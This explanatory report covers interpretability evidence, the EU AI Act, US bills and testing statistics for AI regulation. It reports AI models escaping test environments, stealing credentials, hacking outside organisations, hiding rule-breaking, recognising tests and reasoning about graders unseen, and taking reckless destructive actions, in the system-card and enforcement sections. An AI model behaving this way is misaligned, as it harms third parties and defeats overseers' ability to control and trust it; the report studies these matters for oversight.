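A circuit is a set of components and connections within a model that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. They look for it by activation patching. They run the model on a prompt, replace the activations of one component, *S*, with those from a different prompt, and let the rest of the computation continue:

effect of *S* = *M*(original run) − *M*(run with *S* replaced)

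*M* is a score for the behaviour. For the prompt "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna", *M* could be the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". If replacing one component cuts *M* from 3 to 1, the component has an effect of 2. Newer methods estimate the effects of all the connections at once, which is faster but less exact.

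Circuits rest on experiments, so they can support the causal claim that a particular component contributes to a particular behaviour on particular inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, however, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and models often have backup routes to the same result. If a company reports that it has disabled a harmful circuit, a regulator should still ask for tests that try to bring the behaviour back.

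The claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism is the hardest to support, although a regulator concerned with public safety would value it most. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, but one could exist in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state their coverage, for instance by writing that they found no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of scores. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes verifying that a model lacks dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

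### Would two analysts file the same statement?

Experts can disagree about a mechanism even when it exists. Two research teams published conflicting peer-reviewed explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and a third team later found that both were partly right. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ask how a hospital or a financial regulator could have known which explanation to trust.

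In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often such conflicts would arise in a regulatory file. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to submit technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system". The Act does not mention circuits, but a provider of a large neural network might well offer a circuit as its account of that logic. An auditor would then expect a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, to produce a compatible account.

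Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. An analyst searching for the circuit must decide, among other things, how to score connections, what to replace activations with, how to measure success and how large the circuit may be. Mahale took every option from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any combination of them. Mahale also registered the plan before the main run.

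The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the preset cutoff. A fixed program then converted each circuit into one of nine possible statements, each combining the part of the model most responsible (early, middle or late layers) with the circuit's size (few, a moderate number or many components).

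The flip rate, *F*, is the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

*N* is the number of combinations that produced a statement, and *n*꜀ is the number that produced statement *c*. If five of ten analysts reach one statement, three reach a second and two reach a third, the sum is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 and the denominator is 90, so *F* is about 69%.

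Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, with a 41.1% share, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and many components. The second most common, with 28.5%, was that it depends mainly on late layers and few components, which contradicts the first.

Mahale also proposes a criterion for deciding whether a statement is fit to file:

*π*\* ≥ 1 − *α*

Here *π*\* is the share of the most common statement, and *α* is the tolerance, the share of defensible analyses that may disagree with it. Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance. Even the 20% tolerance requires *π*\* to be at least 80%, about twice the observed share. That standard is not demanding, because two analysts would still disagree in roughly a third of cases if one statement had a share of exactly 80%.

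Mahale then tried to reduce the disagreement by fixing one choice at a time and by removing circuit size from the statement:

| Condition | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All choices vary | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same method of replacing activations | 70.1% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Statement names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Statement names only the layers, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
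| Random circuits of equal size, statement names only the layers | 38.2% |

A standards body could therefore prescribe the measure of success, which is the most influential choice, and most pairs of analysts would still disagree. Circuit size accounts for much of the remaining instability. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, statements based on the real circuits were more consistent than those based on random ones, so the real circuits do carry information about the model.

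Mahale checked which individual examples each circuit got right and found that the circuits succeeded on different ones, so they were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed 60% of the time, but almost entirely by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015. This is evidence against the objection that the different statements are harmless because a model may have several circuits that do the same job.

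The study covers one small model and one task, so it doesn't show whether circuits in a modern system would be more or less stable. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but had not yet run it when the paper came out. One measure of success accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses, compared with 25% in the original plan, because far more circuits failed the cutoff under the other three. The flip rate also gives every combination equal weight, whereas analysts would probably cluster around a few popular settings and disagree less often.

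The filing criterion also has a weakness, since it rewards agreement rather than accuracy. In Mahale's data, circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, because a circuit that large involves so much of the model. A provider could pass by filing an equally broad, uninformative statement. It could also list only the analysis choices that support its preferred statement, although Mahale asks for a citation for every option. A regulator using the criterion would need to approve the list of choices and reject statements too vague to be disproved.

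### Internal evidence in a release assessment

Some developers already use internal evidence when they assess a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. The card covers both the model's behaviour and its internals. *Overview*, a page of published notes on the card, reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped from restricted test environments, stolen credentials and hidden that they had broken rules.

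Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview's network, then estimated which features had most influenced the output, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page from a set of notes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. *Section 4a* of the notes adds that such features were active during rule-breaking even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of it.

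A tester who saw only that a model had deleted a log might attribute it to a mistake, but the features active inside the model made deliberate concealment a more likely explanation. Anthropic also found that the model occasionally worked out internally how a grader would mark its work, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. A developer relying only on the written reasoning would have underestimated how often the model was responding to the test itself.

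Neither finding is conclusive, because each depends on the labels researchers gave the features. A feature that activates on stories about deceit may also activate when a model merely recognises that an action looks deceitful. Anthropic's list includes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", but that feature's activation does not establish that the model felt guilty.

Anthropic also looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test, suppressed them and checked whether its behaviour changed, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. If a model behaves worse after this, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the suppression may not have worked. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of this type of intervention, reports that some of its preregistered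 checks failed and that the effects varied between models.

The internal evidence does not seem to have determined Anthropic's release decision. According to the notes, the company restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, which behavioural tests measure. Interpretability researchers took part, however, in a new 24-hour testing period before staff could use the model as an agent.

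Anthropic used similar evidence for its next models. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Anthropic (2026) nevertheless rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, after disclosures of incidents, it raised the rating to "low". A verbal rating like this combines every kind of evidence, so a regulator cannot tell how much the internal analysis counted unless it also sees what the rating would have been without that analysis.

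### The case that interpretability is already useful

Orgad and colleagues argue that people should judge interpretability by the decisions it improves. They call research "actionable" if its findings guide actions outside interpretability, and they rate it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the results have been tested. They say the field already has successes by this standard, though these are a small part of the literature.

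Examining a model's internals has several uses that matter for regulation. Researchers have used activation patching to investigate whether language models rely too heavily on patients' demographic details when making clinical predictions. Others have used internal signals to predict when a model will make mistakes, so that a service can pass those cases to a person or another system. Developers can also remove specific dangerous knowledge from a model without retraining all of it. None of these uses requires a complete explanation of the model, and users can check each one by its results. For example, a hospital can count how many errors a warning signal catches without knowing why the signal works.

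This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the field because it cannot yet explain a whole model. It is weaker evidence that interpretability is better than simpler methods, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and further training often changed models' behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. Similarly, Barez and colleagues report that AI agents auditing other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations.

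A regulator could therefore ask a developer that says its internal monitor detects deception to run that monitor alongside a cheaper one that reads only the model's outputs, and to report how many extra cases the internal monitor finds. Orgad and colleagues propose a similar policy test of whether interpretability makes monitoring and fixing a model cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing its deployment.

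Outsiders may be unable to use even a successful method, because most techniques require the model's weights, and the companies with the most powerful models generally keep those private. For these models, the developer may be the only party able to produce the internal evidence, which makes agreed ways of checking it more important.

### Standards for auditing the evidence

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop such checks before companies rely on its findings in medicine, transport or finance. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, which are now scattered across forums and private messages. Experts would write guidelines based on the practices that prove reliable, and auditors would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

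Some checks are simple enough for auditors to use now. They can run the method on a model with random weights, which should produce no meaningful explanation. They can repeat the analysis on randomly chosen examples, in case the researchers picked favourable ones. They can also repeat it with different altered prompts, since the choice of prompts can change which components look important. For sparse autoencoders, they can count how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present.

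Lan and colleagues cite precedents, including the minimum reporting rules that biologists adopted for experiments on gene activity and the GRADE system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. They warn against treating any guideline as a definitive checklist and say that an auditing system should be tested in practice before anyone adopts or trusts it. A regulator who wrote one analysis method into law today could lock in a poor choice for years.

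Mahale's protocol avoids that problem because the regulator does not have to decide which analysis is correct. The provider lists the defensible choices, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports what share of the choices support the statement it filed. Barez and colleagues would add other measures, such as how much of the behaviour the explanation covers and whether people can use it to predict what the model will do. The main drawback is the computation required, which would rise steeply with the size of the model.

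Analysts can agree and still be wrong, so auditors also need cases where they already know the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a marker that reveals whether the model is treating a prompt as a test or as real use, and checks whether probes and other methods can recover that state from the activations alone. Before accepting a developer's claim that its tools found no hidden test awareness in a product, a regulator could ask how often the same tools found it in a model known to have it.

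## How laws turn evaluation results into duties and restrictions

An evaluation result has legal force only if a law attaches a consequence to it. Under the EU AI Act, results can help put a general-purpose model in the strictest category, influence whether its developer may release it, and give the European Commission grounds to restrict it. Hiring software and other high-risk systems follow a separate procedure. In the United States, California and New York rely mainly on rules that developers write for themselves, while three proposals in Congress would let a federal regulator block a release.

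### Classifying a general-purpose model

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An unchanged model may therefore stop meeting this standard when a competitor releases a much stronger one.

Benchmarks can help establish whether a model has such capabilities, but the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A company that expects to exceed this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The extra duties then apply unless the company persuades the Commission that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Test results are the obvious evidence for this, but since a weak score would help the company, the Commission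 should check how hard the company's testers tried to bring out the model's full ability.

A model below the line can also enter the category, because the Commission may designate one with equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the amount of computation
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
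- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how independently it works and which tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

A benchmark score is one piece of evidence for a decision that the Commission has to justify. It never puts a model into the category automatically, because the annex assigns no weights to its criteria and sets no pass mark.

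The computation threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers those duties, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the European Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities.

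### From a list of risks to a decision on release

Once a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the company to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Article 55 is short, and the Code fills in the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X, which offers the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show that its own method of doing so is adequate.

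Each signatory first writes a framework in which it defines its own "systemic risk tiers" for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

Before releasing the model, the company works through four steps:

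1. It identifies the risks. The Code's four named risks are compulsory, and the company looks for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, running evaluations and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or as precise as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.
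3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. To do so it applies its tiers or other criteria and adds a safety margin.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again.

The Code's evaluation requirements address many of the criticisms of ordinary benchmarks. Tests must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as Paskov and colleagues recommended. Testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and they need suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests.

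The safety margin has to allow for tests that don't bring out the model's full abilities, improvements to the model after the test, and users who get around the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin. If a company sets a tier at 50% on a hacking test and its model scores 45%, the company decides whether a five-point margin is enough.

The company also makes the final decision. It sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report also includes the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to reveal a rare failure, though the AI Office can ask for more.

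The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The public may therefore be using the model before a regulator has seen all the evidence.

### The exemption for a "similarly safe" model

The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A company that searches properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but it has to count the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. A company may also skip outside testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, so a model could need outside tests for hacking but not for biological weapons.

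The reference model is typically one of the company's own earlier models. It must either have gone through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light, up-to-date benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk, apart from a negligible margin of error.
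- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because a second round of tests would cost money and occupy evaluators who could be examining something new. Under the exemption, the company also doesn't have to give outsiders free access to the model for research on that risk after release.

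Saturated benchmarks weaken the condition on scores. If the reference model were GPT-6 Astra, which has a perfect score on ExploitBench, no successor could score higher on that test, even if it were much better at hacking. The company would have to detect the improvement some other way, and it has a commercial reason not to look very hard. The AI Office could prevent this by refusing to accept benchmarks on which the reference model already has the maximum score.

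Small increases can also add up, because the Code lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, each scoring two points higher than the last, and uses each as the reference for the next. The fifth scores ten points higher than the original reference model, but the Code would not have required outside testing of any of the five. The original, which may predate the Code, does not need outside testing either. Requiring a recent outside evaluation of every reference model would largely solve both problems.

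The company has to justify in the Model Report its use of the exemption, so the AI Office can dispute that justification, but usually only after the model is on sale.

### Adding safety benchmarks to the classification

Article 51 bases classification mainly on capability. In the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" system that would also use safety benchmarks. A model with modest capabilities could then enter the systemic-risk category if tests showed a harmful tendency, such as readily helping with weapons.

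This proposal fits poorly with the staged testing that Vanschoren recommends in the same study. A small model trained partly on chemistry papers and never taught to refuse requests might score low on capability and very badly on weapons safety. A second trigger should catch such a model, but the quick checks in the first stage cover only manipulation and loss of control, so the model would pass them. Vanschoren would then generally exempt it from the weapons test unless it was meant for a sensitive field.

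The opposite case is a leading model that refuses almost every dangerous request. Vanschoren writes of classifying models by "a combination" of the two kinds of result, which could mean that a model must have worrying results on both. The leading model would then fall outside the category, although anyone who stole it or removed its safeguards would have all its abilities. The rest of the study suggests that either result should be enough. If so, safety benchmarks could add models to the category but never remove them.

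| | Weak model that helps with weapons | Weak model that manipulates users | Leading model with good safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51 today | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | Inside |
| Two triggers, every model takes every test | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Two triggers with staged testing | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |

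A short weapons and hacking test in the first stage would correct the first column, but it would need a carefully chosen pass mark. Many models fail more than 10% of AILuminate's prompts, so a strict mark could bring many ordinary models into the category, and Vanschoren warns that too broad a category would burden small developers.

A second trigger also faces a legal obstacle. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the drafters of the Code wanted the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the most advanced models. A weak model that gives only advice people can easily find elsewhere adds little danger and arguably does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The case for a second trigger is better when a weak model has a very large audience, because a chatbot that manipulates millions of people could do serious harm. Annex XIII already lets the Commission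 consider reach.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with the company and may use its formal powers if these are not enough.

The usual first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The company must provide its documentation, which may include test results, risk assessments and incident records. Businesses that build products on a model can also prompt an inquiry by complaining to the AI Office about the model's developer.

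If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can demand, including the model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have.

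This access removes one of the main obstacles to independent interpretability research. With the weights, the Commission's experts could train probes, look for circuits or check a developer's claim that its tools found no hidden awareness of tests in the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluation, which helps keep the test questions secret.

After an evaluation, the Commission can require the company to comply or to reduce a risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Refusing a request or obstructing an evaluation can itself lead to a fine, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini pointed out in The Next Web.

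In urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight suggests a breach of the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release in advance. An incomplete evaluation could matter most here, because the Commission can act without fully proving the breach.

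The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, when the Commission could not yet compel access. The Commission also needs staff to use its powers. The drafters of the Code wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

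### The first requests and the escaped agents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, in two sets. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

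By then the Commission already had two cases to consider. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the testing company Irregular had mistakenly left Claude with real internet access, and Claude used fairly simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

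The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this account to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

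KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, with a possible delay until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings will probably depend on whether an exemption for research applies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. However, under the same provision, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear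 how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly closed environment, and some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating.

On a literal reading, the companies have a reasonable case on the second point. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. Their case on the first point is weaker if the agents ran on a model that customers could already use, because the exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market.

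The Commission could also argue that Article 55 covers risks that arise while a company develops a model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this view because it covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

Even if the exemption protects the test itself, the incident may still be relevant, because signatories of the Code have to take serious incidents and near misses into account when they assess the risks of a model they release. The Commission could therefore ask how an escape in July affected the company's risk assessment of a product it launched in September. If it cannot ask that, the law will have a large gap, because companies often test their models with the safeguards removed.

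Campaigners want the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### A high-risk system's technical file

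A CV-screening tool is normally high-risk because of its use, so test results do not decide its tier. Its maker instead uses them to show that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum level of accuracy. The maker chooses the measures and declares the results in the instructions for use, so it can choose measures that flatter its tool. For example, a tool that rejects every applicant scores high on accuracy when few applicants are suitable. A national authority reading the declaration should look for the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, and for differences between groups.

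The maker also has to compile a technical file before selling the tool. The file describes the tool's design, training data and general logic, and how the maker tested it, with dated and signed test reports. For most listed uses, including hiring, the maker checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Outside bodies check compliance mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment.

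A "substantial modification" can require a new assessment. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. A maker that plans monthly updates can avoid a new assessment for each one by describing them in advance. The authority then needs to know how far the tool's accuracy can fall before an update counts as unplanned.

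National authorities can demand the file, order corrections and remove a tool from the market, but they do not approve hiring software before it goes on sale. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), amendments passed in 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

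Lawfare reports that the Commission originally proposed to make the date depend on whether technical standards and assessment bodies were ready. Standards matter because a system that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The delay does not change the rules for general-purpose models. Until December 2027, an employer can buy a hiring tool without the AI Act's accuracy declaration, though data protection and discrimination law still apply to its use.

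### American laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role.

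The state decides which companies its law covers, and lets each one set the level of danger at which it must act. An evaluation result has legal force only if the company has promised to respond to it. If a company's framework commits it to withholding any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test, and it releases one that scores 60%, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework commits it only to "consider" the result, the same release may break no rule. The law thus gives a cautious company a reason to write a vague framework. The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring measurable tiers, which the Commission can challenge.

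New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires an official to approve a release.

At the federal level, developers have made voluntary commitments in a White House accord, and Congress had passed none of its three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place.

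The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have to decide for itself what counts as dangerous. The regulator could then respond to new kinds of risk, but developers could find it hard to know which test results would stop a release, and a court might ask the regulator to explain why it treated two similar models differently.

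Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model goes on sale, so a launch would wait until the regulator was satisfied with the evidence. Under the EU rules, by contrast, a company that considers its tests good enough can launch, and the Commission has to act to stop it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see models long before release, including at the stage when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This liability needs no threshold, because a court looks at what the model did, but it applies only after the harm. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

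| Rules | Who sets the threshold | Main evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The Act sets the computation line, and the developer sets its risk tiers | Developer's tests, outside tests and, if needed, the Commission's own | The developer, or the Commission through interim or later measures |
| EU, high-risk systems | The Act lists the uses, and the maker declares its accuracy | Technical file | The maker, or national authorities once the product is on sale |
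| California and New York | The state decides who is covered, and the developer sets its risk thresholds | Developer's framework and reports | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluations under the regulator | The regulator |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The regulator, through its approvals | Evaluations before release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
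| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Findings of evaluators inside companies | The regulator |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. No other proposal here would depend so heavily on measurement. To enforce a limit, the regulator would need a scale on which a given gap between successive models always represents the same gain in capability, and many current benchmarks lack this property. A limit tied to ARC-AGI-3 would have been far too strict in the summer, when scores were rising quickly, and useless by November, when the best models were close to the maximum score.

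## Deciding under uncertainty: thresholds and the cost of error

A test result can trigger a legal duty only if someone decides whether the model falls above or below a threshold. Because the result is an estimate, a regulator can restrict a safe model (a false alarm) or allow a dangerous one (a miss). Short calculations show how likely these mistakes are and how much evidence a regulator needs before acting.

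### How precise a score is

Suppose a law restricts any model that succeeds at more than 65% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and a model succeeds at 60 out of 100. The 100 tasks are only a sample, so the model's true success rate may be higher or lower than 60%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance error, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 percentage points, on either side of the score, from roughly 50% to 70%. The regulator therefore cannot rule out that the model's true score is above the 65% threshold.

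Adding tasks narrows the range slowly, because halving its width takes four times as many tasks. The testers would need about 370 tasks for the range around a score of 60% to exclude 65%.

NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. The confidence range for generalised accuracy is wider because it also allows for luck in which questions the designers included. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A regulator usually needs the generalised figure, since a law on hacking covers far more than the 100 tasks in a particular test. Executive Gov reports that a separate NIST draft asks evaluators to publish confidence ranges or standard errors with their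 scores.

### Clean runs and rare failures

The formula above breaks down when a model never fails, because it gives a standard error of zero. Testers can instead ask how high the failure rate could be without a failure having shown up. If a model fails at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

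For 300 clean runs, *r* is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates *r*, a shortcut that *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020), a paper on summarising data streams, calls the "rule of three". The three comes from choosing 95% confidence. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for counting database records, uses 90%, so its limit is 2.3 divided by the number of runs.

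An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate is weak reassurance for a service with a million conversations a day, because that allows up to 10,000 failures daily. Testers would need about three million clean runs to bound the rate at one in a million. At ten minutes each, these would take 57 years if run one after another, though a developer running 10,000 agents at once could finish in about two days. The runs would also need grading, and a grader that wrongly reported one clean run in 1,000 as a failure would leave people with 3,000 false reports to check.

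The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests, and no number of clean runs helps if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Testers rarely fix the number of runs in advance. They stop when the results look good enough, which makes the usual confidence limits too optimistic. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and its developer restarts the count after every failure, without changing the model, until it gets 299 clean runs in a row. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of success, so after 14 attempts the developer is more likely than not to have succeeded.

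*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for when to stop testing that accounts for repeated checks of the results. The paper assumes that developers can fix or plan for the failures they have seen, so it estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. The classic estimate, from 1953, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 12 types of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 1.2%.

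Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it. The developer chooses a tolerance and a confidence level beforehand, such as 1% and 95%, and stops testing when the limit falls below the tolerance. On records of coding agents at work, the method gave tighter limits than the older approach. It still assumes that testers can sample sessions from real use or correct for a known difference between their sample and real use. The limit also covers only the rate of new failures, regardless of their severity.

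### What a flag or a pass means

Even with a precise score, the probability that a model is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are, known as the base rate. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The table compares this test with a weaker one that catches 30% of the dangerous models.

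| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 90% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged | 45 | 15 |
| Safe and flagged | 95 | 95 |
| **Chance that a flagged model is dangerous** | **32%** | **14%** |
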